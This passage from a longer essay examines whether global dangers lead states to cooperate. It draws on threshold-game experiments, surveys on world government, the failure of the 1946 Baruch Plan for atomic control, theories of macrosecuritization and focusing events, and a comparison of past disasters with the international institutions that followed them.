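Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how uncertain a threshold can be before cooperation stops being stable. In their model, players can coordinate on safety only if:

range of possible thresholds ≤ loss to each player ÷ (cost of one more unit − the giver's own benefit from it)

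With the stakes in this experiment, the limit was 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 16 chips. The experiment compared five ranges using 500 students, again with ten groups of ten for each range.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
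| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. With thresholds from 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping, but every group failed once the range widened to 20 chips. The percentages in the top and bottom rows are identical to those from 2012, so the two papers appear to share those groups, and we should not count them as independent confirmations.

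The same formula suggests that uncertainty would matter less if the disaster were worse. In the ten-state example, a loss of 30 allows a range of 30 units, so giving would be stable if the threshold were known to lie between 135 and 165. If the loss were 100, giving 20 each would be stable even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. An existential catastrophe would presumably be far worse for states than the burden of preventing it, so perhaps the danger of extinction could compel cooperation when lesser dangers do not.

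I would not put much weight on this, for three reasons.

The experiments kept the average loss at €15, so they did not test it. Giving nothing would also remain stable however large the loss, as long as no state could reach the lowest possible threshold alone. The formula assumes an upper limit, such as 200 units, beyond which everyone is certain to be safe. Barrett treats this as a special case, and for AI there is no agreed unit for measuring the threshold.

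### More effort, but not enough

An uncertain threshold still leads people to give more than they would with no threshold at all. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added a version of the game in which chips benefited everyone as before but there was no disaster to avoid. Groups bought 49 chips on average in this version, compared with 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when it was known. The paper's theory predicts that purely self-interested players would give nothing when the threshold is uncertain or absent, so people were more generous than predicted in both cases.

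The extra effort barely reduced the risk of disaster, because 77 chips is well below 100, the lowest possible threshold. If states behave the same way, an uncertain danger will lead them to do more than they otherwise would, but not enough to protect themselves. Anyone who counted agreements or spending without asking how much was needed would see this as progress.

### Do early warnings help?

In a real crisis, governments might learn more about the threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of such learning with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played a ten-round game like Milinski's in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could make non-binding pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, but some of these groups received an unexpected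 warning before the sixth round that narrowed the range.

The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 per cent with a known threshold and 42 per cent with an uncertain one. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no real difference, with the chance at 38 per cent. With a warning that narrowed it to $108–$132, the chance was 61 per cent. This narrower warning clearly increased giving in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each version, the higher chance of avoiding disaster could be luck.

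Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe. That was $22 per player, $2 more than an equal share of the expected threshold. Precise information made people try harder, but most groups still accepted a substantial risk to save a small amount.

Groups with an uncertain threshold did much better here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, where they almost never avoided catastrophe. Repeated rounds may have helped by letting players see whether others were keeping their promises. But much of the difference probably comes from the range of possible thresholds. When the threshold might be as low as $0, every dollar contributed reduces the risk, and an average contribution of about $101 out of a possible $240 gives a 42 per cent chance of success. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games with the widest range, the first 100 chips did not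 reduce the risk.

Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, when it may be too late to stop. They, like Barrett and Dannenberg, therefore recommend that countries create penalties of their own, such as restricting trade with states that stay outside a treaty. If a state would lose more from the trade restrictions than it saves by holding back, joining becomes worthwhile as long as others join. But someone has to design the penalty and agree to impose it, so cooperation would not come from fear of the disaster alone.

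### How far do these results apply to states?

Unlike states, most of the players in these experiments had equal resources. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) had groups of six bargain over how to reduce their combined emissions of £100, which also counted as their wealth. The target became stricter every two rounds, and a group that had not agreed by the eighth round kept only 10 per cent of its initial wealth. Every group of equal players agreed by the fourth round. When two rich players had £30 each and four poor players had £10 each, 79 per cent of groups agreed by the fourth round and 86 per cent by the end. The difference between equal and unequal groups is small enough that it could be due to chance.

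Restraint by the rich players seemed to matter most. Across all the versions with unequal players, an average of 1.7 of the two rich players made opening demands that met the target in groups that agreed within two rounds, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. The poor players' opening demands did not differ clearly between these groups. The rich players' influence is partly arithmetic, because the two of them held 60 per cent of the wealth, but powerful states may have a similarly large effect on whether real negotiations succeed.

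The stakes were also tiny, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. It is hard to know which way such low stakes bias the results. People might be more careful when facing a real disaster, but a government that gives up weapons or economic growth also risks far more than a player does if others break their promises. States also have some advantages over the students because they can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheating.

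A more serious limitation is that the threshold games leave out rivalry for power. Players who held back saved money, but the dangerous activity did not make them stronger than the others. Suppose that, among the ten states that know they need 150 units, a state that gives nothing while the others give 15 each gains an advantage over them worth 20. It saves 15 and gains 20, more than the 30 it loses in the disaster, so giving 15 each is no longer stable even though every state knows the exact threshold. The advantage would be worthless if nobody survived, but a government might still pursue it if it doubted the warnings or expected to come through the disaster better than its rivals.

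### Do global dangers make people want a world government?

Governments might also be slow to create common institutions because they think their citizens would object. Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested this assumption in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, using surveys of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned respondents to consider a world government with no further description, a democratic one, one focused on global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, or one that was both democratic and focused on those issues. In 2021 they added versions focused on the COVID-19 pandemic.

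With each country weighted equally, a majority opposed the proposal when it had no further description. Describing the government as democratic, focused on global issues, or both significantly increased support and produced clear majorities. The United States was the only country where no version won a majority.

These results show that the public is more open to the idea than many of its advocates and critics have assumed. They are weaker evidence that danger creates the support, because the proposal for a government focused on global issues also left national governments in control of everything else. Some people may have approved because this limit made the proposal sound less threatening, whether or not it made them think about climate change or war. A cleaner test would describe the same limited government to everyone and remind only half of them of the danger.

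Support was generally higher in poorer, less powerful and less free countries. But a strong institution would need the consent of powerful states, whose people might have to accept limits on their own governments. The United States is the most powerful of these. Survey respondents also give up nothing by expressing support. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an uncertain threshold and a known loss, players proposed group targets more than twice what their groups later gave.

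## Why did the atomic bomb not lead to international control?

In June 1946, less than a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and place the technology under an international authority. Many people expected any future major war to destroy cities and kill millions. If catastrophe compels states to accept international control, this was a likely time for it to happen. The talks failed within about six months, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

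### From a novel to a campaign

H. G. Wells imagined atomic war leading to world government in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), three decades before anyone built an atomic bomb. A war in the 1950s leaves most of the world's capitals burning. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore, renounce their sovereignty and found a world republic, which takes charge of all atomic material. One king only pretends to agree and hides a stock of bombs, which the new government's agents have to hunt down. Verification, or checking that parties to an agreement are keeping it, was also a central problem in 1946.

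In Wells's story, world government comes after a catastrophe, but the campaigners of 1945 wanted to create one without another war. Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that sovereign states in contact with one another will go to war until they live under a common law. His book came out two months before Hiroshima, and the bomb brought it many more readers, including Albert Einstein, who publicly recommended it.

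In *The Atlantic* that November, Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government, and that the Americans entrust the secret of the bomb to it. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. He also contributed to *One World or None* (1946), a collection of essays by leading atomic scientists. In several articles and speeches after 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its temporary monopoly to press the Soviet Union to join an international authority, if necessary by threatening war.

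The campaign won support in the United States. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, had more than 40,000 members by 1949. That year, over 100 members of the House of Representatives backed a resolution in favor of developing the United Nations into a world federation. But the resolution did not require the United States to give anything up, and support for the campaign faded quickly after the Korean War began in 1950.

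In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period for lessons about governing later technologies such as AI. They find that proposals that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. Fear of the bomb was one reason. They also point out that a terrible war had just discredited ordinary politics, that governments were already founding new international bodies, and that the scientists who had built the bomb had the prestige to be heard. But the shock was already wearing off. A week after the American offer, and ten months after "the first shock of horror", The Spectator (1946) thought it would take deliberate effort to keep the question before the public.

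### The American plan

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Neither did. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up the following month. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led a committee to prepare an American position. The committee turned to consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

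The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspection, because the same uranium and many of the same plants can supply either power stations or bombs. Inspectors would have to prove that someone was diverting material from a plant that a state could lawfully run. If only an international authority could run such plants, any other plant of this kind would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

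The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. States could still run power stations and do research, using material that the authority had made unsuitable for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have a large lead. The plan had a technical flaw, because the material cannot be made safe in the way the consultants expected.

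President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American offer. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe his version as more hawkish and friendlier to business. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he described the choice as "World Peace or World Destruction". He said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its knowledge, but only once an adequate control system was working.

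Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council could veto such punishment, so he proposed removing the veto in atomic matters. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that began with disarmament.

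| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Mines and refineries** | The authority owns and runs them | Mainly private industry runs them, under licence or inspection | States keep them |
| **Dangerous plants** | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| **American bombs** | The United States hands them over in phases once the authority exists | The United States disposes of them once controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
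| **Violations** | No special system of punishment | Swift penalties that no state can veto | Penalties under each state's own law; the Security Council veto remains |

### How the talks collapsed

Most of the public argument was about the veto. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But the Soviet position on inspection shifted. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, traces the change through cables between Molotov and Stalin. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification, and the Americans were attacking it for this. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

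On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the outcome "a historic agreement" and described the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But the report had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. According to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history page, the plan was dead by early 1947, though token debate went on into 1948.

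The veto was probably not the most important issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, all pointed out that it would have little effect in a crisis. If a great power broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could respond with anything up to war, whether or not the Security Council had voted. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

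The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted the authority to survey the world's uranium early. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States had given up anything comparable, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process without losing much. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium resources, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

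Suppose the plan had four stages, with the Soviet Union opening its territory in stage one and the United States giving up its bombs in stage four. If Soviet leaders saw a 10 per cent chance of an American withdrawal before each of the last three stages, they would put the chance of completing the plan at 73 per cent. If they saw a 30 per cent chance of withdrawal each time, the chance of completion would be only 34 per cent. Gromyko's proposal gave the Americans a similar problem, because they would have had to destroy their bombs within three months, before they could be confident that inspection worked.

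According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had given up any hope it had for the talks by mid-1946 and continued them for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted a propaganda victory, as well as information about the American programme. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own bomb, so both governments were still preparing for the talks to fail.

### What came instead

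The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and each side came to rely on deterrence.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force in July 1957. Its inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Chesterman includes the IAEA in his list of institutions that followed crises, but the agency was founded twelve years after Hiroshima and was much weaker than the authority the Americans had proposed in 1946. It did not own the world's uranium or dangerous nuclear plants, and it did not restrict existing arsenals.

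The next burst of agreements followed a near miss, an event that people recognised had almost become a disaster. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them. During the crisis, messages between the leaders could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct communications link. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

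The Cuban missile crisis gave the leaders a reason to hurry, but talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and the public was already worried about radioactive fallout. The treaty also avoided the problem of inspection, which had troubled the negotiators in 1946. The Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left those tests out and banned the ones that each side could detect from a distance. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The crisis did not lead to disarmament either, and the Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 by 1986.

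The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection, while the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may also have helped bring about this treaty, but Ireland had been pressing for one since 1958, and the UN General Assembly had unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961.

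In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were probably seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine, which is still fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970.

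Kennedy said this would happen "unless we are successful" in controlling the weapons, so the lower number does not mean he was wrong to worry. Factors other than the treaty may also have kept the number low. American security guarantees gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and some governments may have signed because they had already decided they did not want one. Still, inspection made it easier for a state to forgo the bomb without fearing that its neighbours were secretly building one.

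Judged by inspection with enforcement, the treaty created a fairly strong institution for states without nuclear weapons and a weak one for the states that already had them. The Security Council can punish a state that breaks the rules, as it did with sanctions on North Korea, though these have not made the country disarm. No comparable body can make the five recognised nuclear powers give up their weapons. The dangers of 1945 and 1962 did eventually produce some international control, but mainly over countries other than those that could have started the war people feared.

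### Did fear of the rival outweigh fear of the bomb?

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears examined in his dissertation why states repeatedly fail to protect humanity from threats to its survival. He called this a failure of macrosecuritization, which means getting states to treat something as a threat to all of humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. No world authority can take such measures on humanity's behalf, so he thought the outcome depended on whether the great powers agreed.

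In Sears's account, two ways of describing the danger compete. One treats humanity as the thing to protect, which can allow great powers to cooperate. The other treats the nation as the thing to protect, which makes the technology another part of their rivalry. He used three variables to explain which of these prevails:

- the stability of the distribution of power among states
- the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade each state's public and officials
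- the beliefs of political leaders about the threats they face

The evidence from 1946 fits this explanation quite well. The distribution of power was unstable because the war had left two rivals, only one of which had the bomb. American officials expected to keep that lead for years, while Soviet leaders had reason to fear that a treaty would make it permanent. In the United States, the atomic scientists were famous and well organised, but the armed forces opposed international control, and Truman had chosen Baruch largely to satisfy Congress. The scientists also spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run the American programme.

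American leaders' beliefs also favoured rivalry. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Many officials thought the United States needed the bomb to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, later compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and officials who shared this view had little reason to fear an arms race.

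We might be inferring that fear of the rival outweighed fear of the bomb only because the talks failed. Sears's variables help, since we can assess the balance of power or the influence of the armed forces without knowing how the talks ended. But he applied them to only three cases, including the Biological Weapons Convention and AI, so the explanation may be fitted to the results.

The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Their agreement supports Sears's claim that consensus among great powers matters. It is less clear that they had to put humanity before the nation, because the treaty served their national interests and required little of them.

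### Did the bomb become too useful to give up?

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work but focuses more on timing. In 1945 and 1946, leaders and experts disagreed about whether the bomb threatened all of humanity and justified extraordinary measures. Many scientists thought it did, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have seriously considered international control. In an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, governments had built their defences around the weapon by the time people widely recognised the danger.

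The early doubts were understandable. Fewer than 20 bombs could have killed an enormous number of people but not destroyed civilisation, and nobody knew how large the arsenals would become. By the time there were ten thousand warheads, the threat to humanity was much clearer, but armies, alliances and industries had come to depend on them, which is an example of lock-in.

The article also argues that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars less frequent, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, a leader in office for eight years faces about a 4 per cent chance of one, and might reasonably think that giving up the weapons would be riskier. Over 200 years the chance is about 63 per cent. Rendall, in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people alive now and soon receive most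 of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the expected harm. If every generation makes the same calculation, none gives up the weapons.

Other explanations of the dependence focus less on costs and benefits. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that having nuclear weapons has become part of how some states see themselves, so disarmament threatens their identity even if it would make them safer. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) argues that policymakers "eternalize" such dangers, treating them as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Both explanations are plausible for the decades after 1949, but the identity argument seems weaker for 1946, when no country had been a nuclear power for long.

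The end of the Cold War allows a rough comparison between rivalry and lock-in. If rivalry were the only obstacle, we might expect the great powers to have given up nuclear weapons once it eased. They made large cuts, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, which suggests that rivalry mattered a great deal. But all five recognised nuclear powers kept some weapons, so rivalry was probably not the only obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because governments also worried that rivalry would return, as it has.

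The two accounts imply different strategies. If rivalry is the main obstacle, supporters of international control should wait for relations between the great powers to improve, or try to improve them. If lock-in is the main obstacle, waiting makes control harder to achieve, because states become more dependent each year. In 1946 supporters faced both problems, since rivalry was growing and many people were not yet convinced of the danger.

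### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears wanted states to put the survival of humanity before national security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that people who claim to speak for "humanity" always speak from a particular political position. Treating humanity as a single threatened group can hide large inequalities in who causes the danger and who is exposed to it. It can also give powerful states a reason to set aside ordinary politics. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would carry out emergency measures and present its own interests as everyone's.

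The atomic negotiations partly support this criticism. Baruch told the commission that its members represented "the peoples of the world", but he proposed steps that would have preserved the American advantage until late in the process. Gromyko proposed to call violations a "crime against humanity", while asking the Americans to disarm almost at once. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists attacked Einstein's proposal for world government as a cover for American domination. Einstein did not want American domination, but Russell's proposal to threaten the Soviet Union with war shows why the scientists might have been suspicious. Critics have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, because it lets five states keep the weapons that it forbids to everyone else.

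The danger is still real. A plan can protect everyone and still benefit its author most, and a ban on new nuclear powers probably makes people safer even in countries that resent it. But a government has to decide whether to join before it knows how others will use the institution. An appeal to humanity's survival is unlikely to persuade that government if the state making the appeal would keep the strongest weapons the longest.

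### Could another offer have succeeded?

The easiest concession for the United States would have been to leave the veto in place. If Baruch's critics were right that the veto had little practical value, this would have lost the Americans almost nothing. Gromyko's willingness to accept majority voting in routine inspection suggests that the two sides might then have agreed on more of the text. But the Americans would still have had the bomb while the Soviet Union opened its territory, so Stalin would have had much the same reason to refuse.

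A fairer order of steps would have addressed a larger problem. The United States could, for example, have stopped making bombs while inspectors surveyed both countries. But even under a perfectly balanced timetable, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. If the agreement had collapsed after both sides disarmed, the United States could probably have rebuilt its arsenal before the Soviet Union built its first weapon. The Soviet Union could remove that disadvantage only by learning to make a bomb too.

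Inspection also created a conflict between transparency and security. The Americans would have needed wide access to Soviet territory to be confident that there was no secret programme. Soviet leaders saw such access as a fundamental threat, and they could reasonably suspect that it would help an enemy choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both governments. They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each of which might have been enough.

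Gromyko took a similar view forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits the crash programme that Stalin had already begun. A better offer in 1946 would therefore probably not have led to full international control. A weaker agency that exchanged information and inspected some civilian plants seems more achievable, since states created one in 1957, but it would not have stopped the arms race.

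An earlier offer might have had a better chance. When Bohr approached Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, the Soviet Union was an ally and had not yet begun its crash programme. Telling Stalin about the bomb before using it might have reduced his suspicion, though Soviet spies had already told him much about it. But in 1944 nobody had seen an atomic bomb destroy a city, and Roosevelt's main response was to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

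## When do disasters lead to new international institutions?

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not lead to international control of atomic energy, but some less deadly disasters have led to treaties within months. States adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Cholera reached western Europe in the early 1830s, but governments did not meet to discuss it until 1851 and had no working convention until 1892. The influenza of 1918 killed about 50 million people, and no influenza treaty followed.

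The number of deaths doesn't explain these differences. Researchers who study how disasters change policy have looked instead at how suddenly the harm arrives, who notices it, and whether anyone has a proposal ready.

### What is a focusing event?

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, a disaster or a powerful symbol that pushes a neglected problem onto the agenda. His colleague in the field Thomas Birkland thought this too broad and proposed a definition that researchers could measure. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, report it, a potential focusing event has four features:

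- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm may come.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much political effect one will have.

Two Soviet accidents illustrate the last feature. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The government kept the accident secret, and few people abroad heard of it until an exiled scientist described it in 1976. The Kyshtym accident led to no treaty. The Chernobyl explosion released much more radiation, and the wind carried it across Europe. Swedish monitors detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident.

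Global catastrophes may not fit this definition well. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, the outbreak developed over weeks and months, and the harm was not confined to one place. They compared how several disease outbreaks affected *New York Times* coverage and the record of debates in the US Congress. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, but they found no robust learning that would help with similar dangers. Their data ended in 2020, so this was an early conclusion.

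Most research on focusing events is about earthquakes, floods, oil spills and similar disasters, so it gives little evidence about global catastrophes.

### From attention to a treaty

Many areas of policy change little for years because a small group controls both how people understand the issue and who gets to decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls this a "policy monopoly" and notes that change can come when it breaks down. A disaster can help break it by discrediting the people in charge.

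Attention to a disaster is not enough on its own to change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate. Interest groups then tried to widen the argument or to contain it. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, and DeLeo and colleagues attribute this partly to rival groups filling the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

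A disaster also has to make vetoes less likely. Suppose ten states must all agree to a treaty, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is only 11 per cent. If a disaster raises each state's chance to 95 per cent, the chance of a treaty rises to 60 per cent. Something similar happened inside the United States after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed a new oil pollution law the following year.

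Governments in a hurry usually take up proposals that already exist. The IAEA had published two sets of voluntary guidelines, one in 1984 on helping other states after a nuclear accident and one in 1985 on reporting accidents. After Chernobyl in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international system of prompt warnings, although the Soviet Union had been the state most likely to resist such rules. Negotiators turned the guidelines into two binding conventions that summer.

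The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) came into force on 27 October, a month after states adopted it, because it needed the consent of only three states.

DeLeo and colleagues say the opportunity lasts only while the public and the media are paying attention to the disaster and the recovery. They also cite research suggesting that a single event seldom creates the opportunity, which more often comes from accumulated experience. That fits the nuclear case, where the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had prompted much of the work on the guidelines.

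Most of this evidence comes from domestic politics, especially in the United States. A majority in a national legislature can outvote reluctant members, but a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join. Disasters are therefore likely to produce strong international institutions less often than strong national laws.

### Four factors and three cases

The Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues is about preparing for an AI crisis, but it draws its lessons from other fields. It names four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

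- how leaders frame the event, as an isolated failure or as a shared emergency
- whether somebody has the authority to decide quickly, and others accept that authority as legitimate
- whether existing laws, forums or emergency procedures can turn decisions into action
- whether the main players' incentives are aligned well enough for the reforms to last

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the clearest example of a disaster leading to new international institutions. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to act. Regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries had emergency powers that let them bypass the usual vetoes.

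The new institutions also had predecessors. In April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 group of large economies turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors formed in 1974, published the Basel III rules in December 2010. These raised the capital that banks must hold to absorb losses. Supervisors also began scoring the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

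These rules can be strict for a bank, but they are binding only through national law, and neither body can force a government to adopt them.

WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, cost about $8 billion. In Britain it encrypted files at more than a third of National Health Service trusts. On the first evening, an independent researcher stopped it by registering a web domain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but technically credible, and ministers strengthened central arrangements for handling such attacks.

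Wilkinson and colleagues argue that WannaCry had little effect on international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. A United Nations expert group had already agreed in 2015 to the norm they credit the attack with clarifying, that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. The group's successor broke up without agreement in June 2017, the month after the attack.

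Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a cautionary example, concluding that it produced "little or no durable international architecture". The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce its advice. Governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another for the outbreak. Still, the conclusion is slightly too harsh, since states amended the WHO's binding health regulations in 2024 and adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, though the agreement is not yet in force.

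The four factors are sensible, but three cases are too few to test them. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the paper's cases cover at most three. The factors are also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. For example, we might call an authority legitimate because states followed it, and then use its legitimacy to explain why they followed it.

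Presenting a disaster as a security threat can also help the response at home while making international cooperation harder. British ministers presented COVID-19 this way, which freed money and staff. But a government that treats a disease as a threat to national security may be more inclined to keep vaccines for its own people.

### A longer list of disasters

The following table adds older cases and includes two disasters that led to little. The death tolls are rough, and several are disputed.

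| Disaster | Harm | What followed internationally | Delay | What already existed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cholera in Europe, from the 1830s** | Millions of deaths worldwide | Sanitary convention of 1892 | About 60 years | National quarantine rules |
| **Sinking of the *Titanic*, 1912** | About 1,500 deaths | Convention on safety at sea, 1914 | 21 months | Rules on collisions and radio |
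| **First World War** | 15 to 20 million deaths | League of Nations, 1920 | 14 months after the armistice | Hague peace conferences and a court of arbitration |
| **Gas warfare, from 1915** | About 90,000 deaths | Ban on use, 1925; ban on possession, 1993 | 10 years; 78 years | A limited ban from 1899 |
| **Influenza, 1918** | About 50 million deaths | No influenza treaty | None followed | Sanitary conventions and a health office in Paris |
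| **Second World War** | More than 50 million deaths | United Nations, 1945 | Charter signed before the war ended | League of Nations |
| **Bhopal gas leak, 1984** | Thousands of deaths | Labour convention of 1993, which few states joined | 8 years | International Labour Organization |
| **Chernobyl, 1986** | About 30 early deaths; later toll disputed | Two conventions, 1986 | 5 months | IAEA and its voluntary guidelines |
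| **Financial crisis, 2007–08** | Over $2 trillion in lost asset value | Financial Stability Board, 2009; Basel III, 2010 | 7 and 27 months after Lehman's collapse | Financial Stability Forum and Basel Committee |
| **WannaCry, 2017** | About $8 billion | Very little | None followed | Voluntary United Nations norms |
| **COVID-19, from 2020** | 19 to 36 million excess deaths | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, not in force | Over 5 years | WHO and its health regulations |

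The two world wars, which come first on Chesterman's list of crises, seem to support the causal claim best. But besides frightening people, the wars defeated some of the states that might have opposed a new order and left a few victors able to write its rules, which a pandemic or a reactor accident does not do. Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and China drafted most of the United Nations Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, while the fighting continued.

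The institutions that followed the wars also had large gaps in their powers. The League generally needed unanimity and had no forces of its own. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force against most states, but its permanent members can veto such measures against themselves.

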